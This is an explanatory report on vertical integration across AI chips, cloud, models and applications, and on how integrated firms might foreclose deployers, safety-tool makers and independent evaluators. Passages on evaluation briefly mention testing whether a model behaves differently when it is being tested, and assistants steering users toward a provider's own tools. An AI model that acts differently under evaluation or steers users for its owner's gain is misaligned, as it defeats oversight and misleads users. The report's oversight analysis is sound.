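# How vertical integration in the AI stack affects independent evaluation and oversight

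## The AI stack, integrated firms and the outsiders who check them

Vertical integration means that one firm operates at two or more stages of supplying a product, such as an oil company that drills, refines and runs petrol stations. In artificial intelligence, the stages are chips, cloud computing, models and applications, together called the AI stack. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each operate at all four. Other firms operate at one or two stages and reach the rest through investments and long-term contracts.

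Competition authorities have watched this structure since 2023, mostly out of concern for prices, choice and room for newcomers. It also matters for safety, because people outside the firm that made an AI system do part of the work of finding out whether it is dangerous and limiting the harm if it is. These outsiders include independent evaluators, companies that sell safety tools, and businesses that build products on someone else's model. All of them depend on something that a developer or a cloud company controls. This dependence raises two questions. The first is whether integrated firms can foreclose these outsiders, and whether they do. Foreclosure is refusing, degrading or overpricing something that others need, so that they cannot compete or do their work. The second is whether access duties would make AI safer or less safe. An access duty is a legal obligation to let specified outsiders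 use or inspect something on stated terms.

### The four layers

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the stack in detail. It is a public staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

Chips are the bottom layer of the AI stack. Training and running a large model takes huge numbers of parallel calculations, for which AI developers rely heavily on graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia and AMD design and sell GPUs, and contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, but in early 2025 customers could use those only by renting time on the designer's own cloud. Developers who switch to another company's chips also have to rewrite code, because Nvidia's CUDA platform works only with Nvidia chips and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's.

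Cloud companies put the chips in data centres, add networking, power and cooling, and rent out the computing capacity. The three largest clouds are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

Training produces a model, which in practice is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine its outputs. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others keep them and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Applications are the products people use directly, such as a chatbot, a search page or an office program.

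DoorDash, the delivery company, runs a voice assistant on models it reaches through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Suppose a caller asks about a missing order. DoorDash's software turns the speech into text, adds its own instructions and sends both to Bedrock. Amazon's system checks the account and passes the text to servers that hold the model's weights. Software there splits the text into tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word, and the chips calculate a likely next token, append it, and repeat until the answer is complete. This process of running a trained model is called inference. The answer then returns to DoorDash, which turns it into speech. Either Amazon, as the host, or DoorDash, as the deployer, can install a filter that may block the request or the reply.

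DoorDash handles only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Outsiders can see the model's inner workings or the server traffic logs only if the developer or the host provides them. FTC staff found that at least one cloud host tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other developers' models on its platform, and used the figures in business decisions.

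A deployer can also buy directly from the developer, but cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Even a deployer that buys directly would still rely on the cloud companies that run these marketplaces, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from them.

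### Who stands where

The table shows the main position of eight firms in late 2026 and lists products by family rather than version. A dash marks a layer where the firm has no major business.

| Firm | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, with AI answers |
| Microsoft | Designs Maia | Azure | Its own, including Phi | Copilot in office software |
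| Amazon | Designs Trainium and Inferentia | AWS | Its own, including Nova | Alexa, shopping assistant |
| OpenAI | Helped refine Microsoft's Maia | Rents; Microsoft is a long-standing supplier | GPT | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Helps develop Trainium; leases chips from Broadcom | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Claude | Claude |
| Meta | Designs some for its own use | Own data centres | Its own | AI features in Facebook and Instagram |
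| SpaceX/xAI | Buys GPUs | Rents out capacity at its Colossus sites | Grok | Grok |
| Nvidia | Designs GPUs; owns CUDA | Supplies the cloud companies | Open models, including Nemotron | — |

SpaceX is in the table because it now owns xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded, and sells computing power to a competitor, Anthropic. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists access to GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 among Anthropic's recent supply agreements.

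Google and Amazon built much of their position by buying companies. Google bought the research company DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and the team there now builds Gemini. Amazon paid a reported $370 million in 2015 for Annapurna Labs, which designs its chips. Such purchases put several layers of the stack under one management, which can decide which layers outsiders may use. Deals in 2024 came close to being acquisitions. Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection, Amazon those of Adept and Google those of Character.AI, and each deal reportedly included a licence to the start-up's technology.

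No cloud company owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright, but both have tied themselves to cloud companies through shares, loans and purchase commitments.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to produce their agreements and related internal documents. Its staff published the results a year later, with names and figures blacked out to protect trade secrets. Many findings therefore refer to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

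By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The cloud companies received equity or rights to profits, and several deals also gave them a share of revenue. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights.

Much of the money was to return to the investors as cloud revenue, which the FTC staff called circular spending. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI had promised Microsoft an amount that press reports put only at "billions". This arrangement also limits the investor's risk, because the data centres remain usable if the partner fails. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

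The partnerships gave cloud providers less control over developers than ownership would have, but that control was not trivial. Azure was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024. At least one partnership in effect required the developer to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as on its own API, so it could not release a new model to its own customers first.

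The findings on information matter most for oversight. Cloud companies got access to some of their partners' core technology, including models and development methods. Under at least one deal, employees of one firm worked inside the other's teams, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company tracked its partner's weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. So a developer can open a model to another company's engineers when it has a commercial reason, which weakens any claim that deep access for outsiders is unworkable.

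The Commission itself was divided over how much to infer from these findings. The staff ended with a list of "areas to watch", including the possibility that a cloud company might limit computing power for developers other than its partner. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts but called that part speculation, arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement. The objection is fair within limits. The staff documented contract terms and internal motives, but said they had not analysed the effect on competition.

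### What has changed since

The Microsoft–OpenAI terms above date from January 2025 and can't be relied on to describe the current contract. More recent information is available for Anthropic, which had to disclose its commitments when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

Some of these sums have grown more than tenfold. EconoTimes reported that Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, and that Anthropic has now committed at least $110 billion to AWS over the ten years to April 2036. Google has an option on up to $10 billion of shares at the listing price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Amazon does not disclose its percentage, but in June Fortune (2026) reported estimates in the mid-to-high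 teens.

Microsoft, which the FTC studied only as OpenAI's partner, now supplies Anthropic too. Under the amended filing, Anthropic must pay at least $276 billion to three cloud providers, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that payments are due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, though Anthropic must pay for it even if it goes unused. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts chip leases from Broadcom at a further $161.2 billion. Broadcom will in effect lend Anthropic up to $42 billion of that by accepting notes as payment, normally at 9% interest.

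Anthropic has several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to cut it off. But it has committed itself for years to suppliers that it also describes as competitors, and two of the three big cloud providers are major investors in it.

Tracing such ties from outside takes a lot of work, even when the law requires disclosure. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships. Both sides named only four of them, and someone who read only the prospectus would have missed six.

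### Why observers disagree about concentration

The AI market looks competitive when measured by the number of models. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) pointed to a growing number of diverse models, steady investment in newcomers, and open models that spare small firms the cost of building from scratch. They judged that the big cloud providers had, on balance, helped AI competition so far. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few firms would dominate AI as they had search and social media. They thought the main causes of that dominance were mostly absent in AI, since a chatbot does not become more useful when one's friends use it, usage data improves a model less directly than it improves a search engine, and providers charge for their better models, so a newcomer can compete on price. They also surveyed business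 leaders and found companies using several providers at once.

Both papers disclose ties to the industry. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of the first project, and three of the second paper's authors had advised technology firms, including Microsoft on its OpenAI partnership. Yet neither paper describes the market as open at every level. Meyers and Bourreau found that the big cloud providers had a very strong position in AI computing, and that their share of AI developers' business appeared to be larger than their share of ordinary cloud customers' business. Asoni and colleagues found the upstream layers more concentrated than the downstream ones.

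*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) starts with those upstream layers. Many models can run on the same few clouds and chips, so a customer with many models to choose from may still depend on very few suppliers. Marciniak argues that the owners of this infrastructure act as a kind of private government, because their terms of service can determine what research is allowed and who loses an account. The article is a narrative review with no measurements of its own, but its point about shared suppliers fits Anthropic's filings well. Much of the disagreement is about what to count, and the rest is about whether firms that now run fairly open platforms will close them once that becomes profitable.

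### What the outsiders need

An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Some tests need only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Others need white-box access to the model's internal workings, for instance to look for signs that it behaves differently when being tested. Evaluators also need freedom to publish, because findings that the developer suppresses can't protect people outside the company. They need computing power too. Marciniak notes that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced systems.

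Makers of safety tools sell software that tests, filters or monitors a model's behaviour. They need a technical hook, a point in the system where their software can read the traffic and, if necessary, stop it. A filter has to sit between the application and the model. A monitor for an AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions, needs a record of those actions. The company that owns the hook may sell a rival product. Microsoft, for example, advertises its own content filtering as a reason to buy OpenAI's models through Azure.

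Deployers, the companies that build products on a model they did not make, need continued access to a version they have had time to test, at a price they can plan around. Snap built its My AI chatbot on OpenAI's API and would have had no product without it. Deployers are mainly customers, and their claim to be a check on safety is the weakest of the three. But they see how a model fails with real users, and they can switch suppliers if theirs is careless.

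Concentration matters most for that last option. A deployer with five good models to choose from can switch if one developer refuses it, though it may have to do some rewriting. A filter maker can often sell to users of another platform. But an evaluator who wants to know whether Claude is dangerous can't find out by testing Gemini, so each developer of a closed model has a monopoly over the access needed to evaluate it, however many competitors it has. This is as true of a stand-alone developer as of Google, but integration can give a firm another reason to refuse access and more places in the stack at which to refuse it.

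## When a supplier gains by refusing or degrading access

A supplier that refuses to sell to a competitor gives up the money the competitor would have paid. In the 1970s, Richard Posner and Robert Bork, legal scholars of the Chicago school, made this the core of an influential argument that foreclosure, or shutting rivals out, rarely makes sense for the firm doing it. They held that a monopolist can collect its whole profit at the stage it already controls, so it gains nothing by taking over the next stage and loses a good customer if it shuts out an efficient rival there.

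Suppose one developer owns the only model good enough for some job, and users will pay up to 10 for an application that does it. Running the model costs 2 per user. The developer's own application costs another 3 per user, while a rival's costs 2. The rival can pay up to 8 for access and still break even, so the developer can earn up to 8 − 2 = 6 per user by selling it access. Serving users directly earns the developer 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 per user. Refusing access would therefore cost the developer up to 1 per user, which is the rival's cost advantage.

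*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes Posner's illustration of a computer monopolist whose customers also need punch cards. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten cards. The monopolist can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer buy cards elsewhere at a cent each. If it instead insists on selling the cards itself at 10 cents each, it has to give the machine time away.

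The argument is correct if the upstream firm is a true monopolist and the firms below it use its product in fixed proportions, at a cost per unit that does not change with scale. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) lists these assumptions in a footnote and adds that few industries have this structure. Later theorists have often relaxed one assumption at a time to find out whether exclusion becomes profitable.

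### When the price of access has a ceiling

The example assumes that the developer can charge 8 for access. If something holds the price down to 5, selling to the rival earns the developer 5 − 2 = 3 per user, while serving the user directly still earns 5. The rival is still the cheaper producer, but the developer no longer receives the benefit of the rival's efficiency.

After a refusal, a share *d* of the rival's lost customers will move to the developer's application, and the rest will pick another product or do without. For each customer the rival loses, the developer gives up 3 and gains an average of 5*d*, so refusal is profitable when *d* is above 3/5. This break-even share is the profit from selling access divided by the profit from serving the user directly. At the full price of 8, it rises to 6/5. Since *d* can't exceed 1, refusal is then unprofitable and the Chicago result holds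 again.

| Price of access | Profit from selling access | Profit from serving the user | Share of the rival's lost customers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 120% (impossible) |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

Some of the lost customers may switch to a third application built on the same model, and the developer still earns 3 on each. If a quarter do, the developer needs only 45% of the lost customers to switch to its own product.

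Whether refusal works depends on what sets the price ceiling. If competition sets it, because another developer offers an equally good model at 5, the refused rival buys that model and keeps its customers. Then *d* falls close to zero and refusal fails. If a regulator sets the price of a model that has no substitute, the rival has no other model to buy. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) describes this effect in regulated industries. A firm that is not allowed to earn much on its bottleneck will try to earn it in the adjacent competitive market, and it can do that only by foreclosing access.

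A price ceiling also gives the developer a motive to degrade access if the rule doesn't cover quality. Suppose the developer gives the rival slower service, so that users value the rival's application at 9 instead of 10. Without a ceiling, the rival could then pay only 7 for access, and the developer would bear the loss. With the price fixed at 5, the developer still earns 3 on every customer who stays with the rival, and earns 5 on every customer who switches to its own application. Rey and Tirole note that regulated access prices can lead the owner of a network to delay connecting competitors or to connect them badly.

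This calculation applies to deployers and makers of safety tools whose products compete with the developer's own, but not to independent evaluators, who take no customers from the developer.

### Promises that a monopolist cannot keep

Exclusion can be profitable even without a ceiling, for a reason the Chicago argument overlooked. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, showed that a monopolist selling to competing firms may be unable to collect the full monopoly profit, because it cannot credibly promise each buyer to limit supply to the others.

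In a second example, a developer sells access to its model to two identical applications. Users pay a price of 14 minus the total quantity sold. Each unit costs the developer 2 to supply, and the applications have no costs of their own. Total profit is highest at 6 units, which sell at 8 each and yield 6 × (8 − 2) = 36. The developer would like to charge each application 24 for 3 units and keep all of this profit.

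Once one application company has signed, the developer can earn more by secretly selling the other 4.5 units instead of 3. The retail price falls to 6.5, and the profit that the developer and the second buyer can share rises from 18 to 20.25. The first buyer paid 24 for units that now bring in only 19.5. If contracts are secret, each buyer foresees this and refuses to pay 24. When each expects the other's deal to stay the same, the developer sells 4 units to each, at a retail price of 6, and earns a profit of 32. More competition among buyers reduces that profit further, to about 12 with ten buyers instead of two.

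Merging with one application solves the developer's problem. Every unit it sold to the other application would now lower the price of its own product, so it stops selling to that application, supplies 6 units itself and earns 36. Users pay 8 instead of 6. Rey and Tirole describe the motive as protecting monopoly power rather than extending it. They compare the developer to a patent owner, who can't charge much for a licence if buyers expect many more to be sold.

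The mechanism depends on secret or renegotiable terms. If the makers of both applications can see both contracts, the developer gets its 36 without excluding anyone. A developer that sells to everyone at one published price therefore has less of this incentive to integrate than one that negotiates privately with a few large customers. Rey and Tirole show that a rule against discriminating between buyers can help the monopolist, because it stops the secret discounts that were pushing prices down. They leave out other benefits such a rule may have.

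Continued supply to rivals also does not prove that a firm is treating them fairly. If a rival can turn to an inferior source, an integrated supplier does best by continuing to sell to it, offering roughly what that source would, but at a slightly lower price. Because weaker AI models are widely available, this is a more realistic form of foreclosure in the AI market than refusing to sell.

### Scarce capacity and guaranteed customers

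Hart and Tirole found two further motives that don't require anyone to hold back output. One arises when suppliers can't meet all their customers' demand. A customer may merge with a supplier so that the scarce product goes to it and not to its competitors. Output doesn't fall at first, but the competitors lose a source of supply. If one of them gives up, its remaining supplier loses a buyer and may stop investing too. To prevent that, the remaining supplier may respond to the first merger by merging with the threatened firm.

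Suppliers of computing power for AI might gain by refusing or degrading access. FTC staff raised this worry, and Commissioner Ferguson called it speculation. The theory makes the worry coherent but is not evidence that any cloud company has acted this way. It also fits the present market imperfectly, because Hart and Tirole's model ends with suppliers and buyers merged in pairs, whereas Anthropic has long contracts with several clouds at once, which give it some of the security a merger would.

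The other motive arises in the opposite situation, when suppliers have spare capacity and one of them merges with a customer to guarantee that customer's business. The merger then directly harms the competing supplier. Cloud companies have achieved part of this by contract, through spending commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, since money promised to one cloud company can't be spent at another.

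Hart and Tirole cautiously concluded from these results that competition authorities should look hardest at mergers involving large or low-cost firms, and at those involving firms that traded heavily with outsiders before the merger. A merger between two firms that already dealt mostly with each other can harm fewer outsiders.

### Making rivals' work dearer

A supplier can also profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if they stay in business. Salop and Scheffman contrasted this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive rivals out and hopes to recover the money later. A rival cuts its output soon after its costs rise, so the dominant firm can raise its price or market share at once. The dominant firm doesn't need large reserves to cover losses, and its threat is more believable because carrying it out is profitable.

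In Salop and Scheffman's model, raising rivals' costs is profitable if, at unchanged output, it increases the price the dominant firm can charge by more than that firm's average cost. Suppose a new technical requirement adds 1 per unit to the rivals' costs and 0.20 to the dominant firm's, and the market price rises by 0.60. The dominant firm gains 0.40 on every unit. The price rises more when customers have few alternatives and less when they can easily do without the product. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that already meets it.

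A well-known case of degraded access involves the computer systems that major US airlines developed for travel agents to book flights. As Rey and Tirole recount, smaller airlines were widely thought to pay high prices to be listed and to receive poor positions on the screen, which mattered because most agents did not scroll far. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, tried to impose equal access in price and quality, but let the major airlines keep the systems. An AI assistant that chooses which shop, airline or software tool to use for its owner is in a similar position to these booking systems.

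A refused rival can turn to other suppliers, so the effect of a refusal depends on how they respond. They may charge the rival more if they know it has lost an alternative. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) includes these independent suppliers' incentives in a full model of vertical mergers. In that model, foreclosure can occur in equilibrium, where each firm is doing the best it can given what the others do. Hart and Tirole were wary of some foreclosure models of the time, which assumed that an integrated supplier could commit to not undercutting a rival seller. Without that commitment, the higher price may tempt the integrated firm back into the market, which would bring the refused rival's costs back down.

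### Losing money now to keep a monopoly

Whinston raised a different objection to the Chicago argument, that a rival in the second market may need a minimum number of customers to survive. If it has fixed costs of 100 and earns 2 per customer, it needs 50 customers. A monopolist that ties its own version to a product everyone wants, selling the two only as a package, can push the rival below 50 even if customers prefer the rival's version. The standard Chicago examples ruled this out by assuming that the second market was perfectly competitive, with no economies of scale, so nothing the monopolist did could change which firms were in it.

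Tying often works only if the monopolist can commit to it in advance, for example by designing the two products so that they can't be separated. Whinston also found that if every use of the rival's product requires the monopolist's component, the monopolist gains when that product is better and cheaper, much as in the Chicago example. Exclusion can become profitable once some customers could manage with an inferior substitute for the component, or once the rival's product has a second use that doesn't require it. So weaker open models, which give deployers a fallback, also remove one of the conditions under which theory rules out exclusion.

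Carlton and Waldman, in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, showed that a monopolist can use tying to preserve its position into later periods or extend it into a newly emerging market. The result depends on the cost of entry and on network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Asoni and colleagues found network effects largely missing from chatbots, so in AI the cost of entry is the more likely obstacle.

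*Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2018) describes an integrated firm that refuses to supply an efficient rival, even though it loses money by refusing at first. The refusal deprives the rival of profits it needs to become established. The firm benefits later, either by deterring a new supplier from entering upstream or by extracting more from one that enters anyway.

In the original example, refusing for two years earns the developer 5 + 5 = 10 per user. Supplying the rival earns 6 in the first year. It earns another 6 in the second year unless the rival has by then obtained its own model and taken the whole market. If the chance of that is above one third, supplying earns less than 10 on average, so refusing is more profitable. This assumes that refusing removes the threat entirely, which overstates the benefit of refusing when other developers are willing to supply the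 rival.

Customers' fear of exclusion can also lead a supplier to separate its businesses. In 1995 the American telephone company AT&T decided to split off its equipment business, many of whose customers were local telephone companies about to become AT&T's competitors. According to Rey and Tirole, these customers might have bought elsewhere for fear that AT&T would favour its own network. A supplier is better off separating voluntarily when it would lose more from departing customers than it would gain from excluding rivals. A model developer that launches products in competition with its own API customers also risks losing them.

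### What integration can improve

Integration can also lower prices. In the second example, the price is 14 minus the quantity sold, and the model costs 2 per unit. If a single application buys the model at a fixed price per unit, the developer does best by charging 8, and the application adds its own markup and sells 3 units at 11. A merged firm would sell 6 units at 8, so users would pay less and the firms' combined profit would rise from 27 to 36. The merger avoids two successive markups, a problem economists call double marginalisation. The merged firm charges 8 in both versions of the example, so whether users benefit depends on what the merger replaces. The price falls from 11 if it replaces successive markups, but rises from 6 if it replaces two applications with secretly negotiated contracts.

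Hart and Tirole excluded this benefit from their model by letting firms combine a fixed fee with a price per unit, which removes the second markup without a merger. They gave more weight to investment. A firm that builds something useful mainly to one partner risks hold-up, meaning that the partner can demand better terms once the firm has spent the money. Common ownership reduces that risk and can increase investment. It also has drawbacks, such as weaker incentives for managers who no longer own the results of their work. Because hold-up and foreclosure both tend to arise in markets with few firms, Hart and Tirole thought it hard to tell from a market's structure which of the two explains a merger.

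*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) examines this trade-off for AI in a theoretical model. A deployer adapts one developer's foundation model in the first period, and an entrant offers a second in the next. By using the first model, the deployer learns to adapt it at lower cost, but this knowledge does not carry over to the entrant's model. If the first developer and the deployer merge, the deployer no longer pays a licence fee, so it invests more in adaptation. But the merged firm must stay with its own model, even if the entrant's would be cheaper to adapt.

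In the paper's model, integration benefits both the merging firms and users when learning is strong, and can harm both when it is weak. In an illustrative example with no learning, the merger raises the application's quality in the first period from about 3.1 to 6.3 but lowers it in the second from 14.1 to 6.3. The benefit to users over both periods falls from about 104 to 39. For users to gain from the merger, the first period's experience has to cut the later cost of adapting the same model by slightly more than half. A reduction that large is plausible for a product built closely around a single model, but harder to achieve for a deployer whose software can switch models easily.

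These values are invented and assume that the two models are about equally capable. Much of the harm also comes from the requirement to use one model for everything. In a variant where the merged firm may use the entrant's model for part of its work, it does so when that is more profitable, and welfare is higher than under complete exclusivity.

### A formula for degraded quality

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper that applies foreclosure theory to named AI firms, examines whether a model's owner would degrade access for competing deployers. In the paper's setup, a provider sells API access to rival applications and runs one of its own. It chooses the quality of the inference service that each application receives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality covers speed, reliability, the length of text the model accepts, and access to features.

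The provider gains from giving its own application better service, because it attracts users. It also gains from giving rivals worse service, because some of their users come over. Against that, poor service drives rivals away, and the provider loses their API fees. Better service also costs more to supply, at an increasing rate. Besanson combines these effects in one equation for the quality gap:

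Δq = (1/γ) × [ α mᵤ sᵤ (1 − sᵤ + s) − pρη / qᵢ ]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Δq | Quality gap: qᵤ, the provider's own quality, minus qᵢ, each rival's | 0.27 (reported result) |
| α | Share of an application's quality that depends on inference | 0.80 |
| mᵤ | Provider's profit margin on its own application | 0.40 |
| sᵤ | Market share of the provider's application | Not stated |
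| s | Market share of each rival | Not stated; there are 20 rivals |
| p | Price of API access | 0.15 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters or stays | 0.5 |
| η | Percentage change in ρ when rivals' quality changes by 1% | 0.5 |
| γ | How fast the cost of supplying quality rises | 1.0 |

The first term in the brackets is the gain from winning users, and the second is the API revenue at risk. The gap widens when inference matters more to the product or when the supplier's own application is more profitable. It narrows when API access earns more or when rivals leave more readily. As in the 3/5 test, but in a smoother form, a supplier has little reason to degrade access if selling it earns a lot compared with serving users itself.

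Besanson adds that a provider may treat everyone equally while deployers are deciding whether to build on its model. Once they have built on it, switching costs them money, so the provider can lower the quality of service they get until staying is no better than paying to switch. Besanson acknowledges that this strategy is weaker when deployers use software that routes requests among several models, because it makes switching cheaper.

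The paper covers two other forms of discrimination. Assistants can steer users towards the provider's own tools, and providers can reserve stronger models for selected customers. Steering increases with the provider's margin, users' inattention and the difficulty of checking the assistant's choices afterwards. The paper gives the counterexample of Microsoft, which is in a position to favour its partner OpenAI, but by March 2026 users could also select Anthropic's Claude in its Copilot products. Besanson attributes this to competition and regulatory scrutiny.

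### Recalculating Google's gap

Besanson reports a gap of about 0.27 for Google, with a range of 0.20 to 0.33, the highest of the firms in the paper. OpenAI is next at 0.20, and Anthropic's consumer business is at 0.02. Readers should be able to reproduce these figures by putting the listed values into the formula, but for Google this gives a different result with the opposite sign.

The appendix derives the formula from two conditions, one for each kind of quality. At the provider's best choice, a little more quality for its own application brings in exactly as much as it costs:

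qᵤ = α mᵤ sᵤ (1 − sᵤ) / γ = 0.32 × sᵤ (1 − sᵤ)

The paper doesn't give Google's market share, but the problem with the result remains whatever the share is. The product sᵤ (1 − sᵤ) is at most 0.25, when the share is one half, so the quality of Google's own application is at most 0.08.

The condition for the rivals' quality balances API revenue against lost users and the cost of supply:

γ qᵢ = pρη / qᵢ − α mᵤ sᵤ s

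pρη is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375. The last term is at most 0.004, when Google has half the market and 20 rivals split the rest. Solving for qᵢ gives about 0.19, so the gap is 0.08 − 0.19 = −0.11. Every other division of the market makes the gap more negative. In the model, at the stated values, Google therefore gives its competitors better service than it gives itself.

That prediction is implausible. To prevent it, the paper includes an extra cost for serving rivals better than oneself, but the calibration sets this cost to zero. A large cost would raise the gap to zero, but not above it.

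Lower API revenue does not reproduce the published number either. If the second term of the formula is set to zero, so that Google loses nothing by driving rivals away, the gap reaches only 0.084. Replacing the 20 rivals with one that holds the rest of the market raises the maximum to 0.16, which is still below the reported range.

The cause may be a mismatch of units. The model's pricing equation sets the margin on an application at 1/(1 − sᵤ), which is never less than 1, but the calibration uses 0.40, a figure inferred from company accounts and analysts' estimates. With the equation's margin, the gap turns positive once Google's application has about 24% of the market, and it reaches 0.27 at just under 60%. So the theory can produce a gap of the published size, but only with a market share not given in the paper and a margin that contradicts the paper's table.

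The ranking of firms has a separate problem. Besanson says it depends mainly on the profit margin and on a score for how many products and platforms a firm controls (0.92 for Google and 0.70 for OpenAI), but the formula includes neither that score nor the one for switching costs. At equal market shares, the formula ranks OpenAI above Google because OpenAI's higher margin (0.50 against 0.40) outweighs its slightly lower dependence on inference (0.75 against 0.80). The paper lists no margin for Anthropic, so nobody can reproduce the 0.02.

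The errors carry over into the paper's larger claims. Its estimate of $66 billion a year in lost welfare and its finding that Google meets every condition for the conduct rules the paper proposes both start from the gaps. Besanson warns repeatedly that the numbers are illustrations and not statistical estimates, but that warning only covers uncertainty in the inputs and doesn't excuse results that don't follow from them.

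Most of the directional results still hold when the two conditions are solved together with market shares held fixed. The gap is wider when inference matters more or the provider's margin is higher, and narrower when API access is more expensive or rivals are quicker to leave. The exception is the result for infrastructure costs. At the listed values, the gap is negative and rises towards zero as quality becomes more expensive to supply, rather than shrinking as Besanson says, because rivals' quality falls by more than Google's.

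Even the surviving results lean towards degradation because the model assumes that a rival pays a fixed fee for access, however many users it has. Under that assumption, the provider loses revenue only if the rival leaves altogether. But API customers usually pay for each unit of text they process, so the provider loses revenue as soon as a user abandons a degraded application. A provider that charges by use therefore has less reason to degrade access than the formula implies, and even less if the lost users go to applications built on a competitor's model.

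Measuring access directly would be more informative than refining guesses at the inputs. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own application and its public API at the same time, and repeating this for months. The tester would compare speed, errors and available features, allowing for differences in price tier and volume. The comparison can't be exact, because the provider's application may include search, stored answers or instructions that API customers don't get, and some of those are legitimate product features.

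As of April 2026, no systematic measurements of this kind were public. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code, its programming tool, over competing tools that run on the same models. Developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse before its successor came out, and some suspected Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson leaves the cause open, because a capacity shortage or a change in what customers asked the model to do could have produced the same complaints.

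## Developers' control over what independent evaluators test and publish

An independent evaluator does not compete with the developer and usually brings it no revenue. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR took no payment, and Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer can turn METR away without losing the fees a deployer would pay, and doing so removes the risk of a damaging report.

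Suppose an evaluation costs the developer 2 units in staff time and computing power. A good finding is worth 5, in trust from customers and investors, and a bad one costs 50, in lost sales and delayed releases. If the chance of a bad finding is 20%, allowing the evaluation is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 − 2 = −8 on average. The developer will refuse unless it would lose more than 8 units by refusing, for example because customers take a refusal as a bad sign.

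Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer gains 5 from a favourable report, loses 50 from an unfavourable one, and spends 2 on letting the evaluator in. If the report has an 80% chance of being favourable, access is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 − 2 = −8 to the developer, so it refuses. A veto over publication removes the risk of losing 50 and raises the value to 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, so the developer agrees, but the public sees only the favourable reports. This is why control over publication matters as much as access. The veto loses much of its value if people know that an evaluation took place, because they can then treat silence as bad news.

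A developer that owns no chips, cloud or applications can have the same motive as Google to refuse.

### How a developer can limit an evaluation

Developers usually negotiate deep access with evaluators one contract at a time, and the terms rarely become public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can strongly influence when an assessment that uses this access happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

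A developer's influence over independent evaluation begins with the choice of evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer that picks its own evaluators can favour lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

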